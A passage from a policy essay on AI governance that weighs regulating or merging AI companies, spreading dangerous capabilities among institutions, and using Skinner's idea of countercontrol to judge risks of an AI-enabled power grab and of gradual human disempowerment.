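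A third option is to limit the pace of all three companies but leave them separate. The regulator could stop them from training a model, but it would not own the models or command the people who build them, so its power would be less dangerous than the power to use the models. A president could still abuse it by having the regulator halt every company except a friend's, which would leave a single project, as a merger would. Setting the same limits for every company, with a right to challenge them in court, would make that harder. This option keeps most of the protection that separate companies offer and removes much of the domestic race, but like a merger, it does little to slow foreign rivals.

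Access to a dangerous capability can likewise be widened without giving it to everyone. Forethought judges the danger of a coup highest when only one person or group can use such a capability, but giving it to the whole public would arm terrorists and hostile states. Sharing it among several institutions that can watch one another reduces the danger of a coup without creating as much danger from outsiders, so choosing between one holder and several is easier than choosing between one holder and everyone.

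### Can people still refuse, leave or remove those in charge?

Skinner's term countercontrol suggests judging these arrangements by whether the people affected can still refuse, leave, or remove those in charge. People who fear a power grab can accept this standard because these abilities are how people stop a power grab. The same abilities also give any ruler or company a reason to treat people well, so those who fear gradual disempowerment can accept it too.

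By this standard, requiring several people to approve an order is better than relying on AI to refuse it, because more people can then refuse. An AI that refuses may stop the same order, but it gives only its developer a say. The Illinois law adds a little countercontrol through its protection of staff who report dangers and through an attorney general whom voters can replace. European officials can remove a model from their market, but few Europeans have a direct say in when they do. The accord gives the public no new way to refuse anything.

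A customer, engineer or general who distrusts a single joint project has nowhere else to go. Three companies are better in this respect, but only if they differ in ways that matter. If competition makes all three drop the same safeguard, a customer who switches companies still won't get it.

The standard needs some additions before it can guide policy. People rarely resist what they do not notice, as the lottery showed, so they also need information from auditors, journalists or staff who can speak safely. And their refusal has to make things harder for the controller, which it won't do if nobody needs them.

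Investigators could track the risks of a power grab and of gradual disempowerment by measuring how many people would have to refuse before an unlawful order failed, how long it would take to remove the head of an AI project, and what share of government revenue depends on people's work. If the number of people who would have to refuse fell from thousands to five, the danger of a power grab would have grown even if nobody was plotting one. A steady fall in the share of revenue that depends on people's work would be a sign of gradual disempowerment, even if every election went ahead as normal.

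Countercontrol can also protect the powerful, as it did at OpenAI in 2023. An AI company that threatens to move abroad rather than pay tax is using countercontrol too. So it matters who can refuse, and whether the people with the most at stake have any leverage. Foreigners, for example, cannot vote in the country whose AI affects them, so protecting them takes treaties as well as goodwill.

Requiring that leaders be removable also doesn't settle how power should be used. A majority that can remove its leaders may still demand that they mistreat a minority, and voters frightened of a foreign rival may insist on a faster race to build advanced AI. Courts and constitutional rights exist partly to block such demands. A good arrangement therefore keeps leaders removable and also limits the power of those who can remove them.

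The two camps would still apply the standard differently. People who fear particular controllers would look first for anyone who can't be removed from power, even if that person had behaved well so far. Those who fear diffuse control would check whether most of the population still has something to withhold, even if every leader was removable. A country could pass one of these tests and fail the other. If every presidential candidate depends on the same AI companies for revenue, voters can replace the president without much changing how they are governed. If a president can't be dismissed but still needs millions of workers and soldiers, people have lost an important protection but can still refuse to work or serve.
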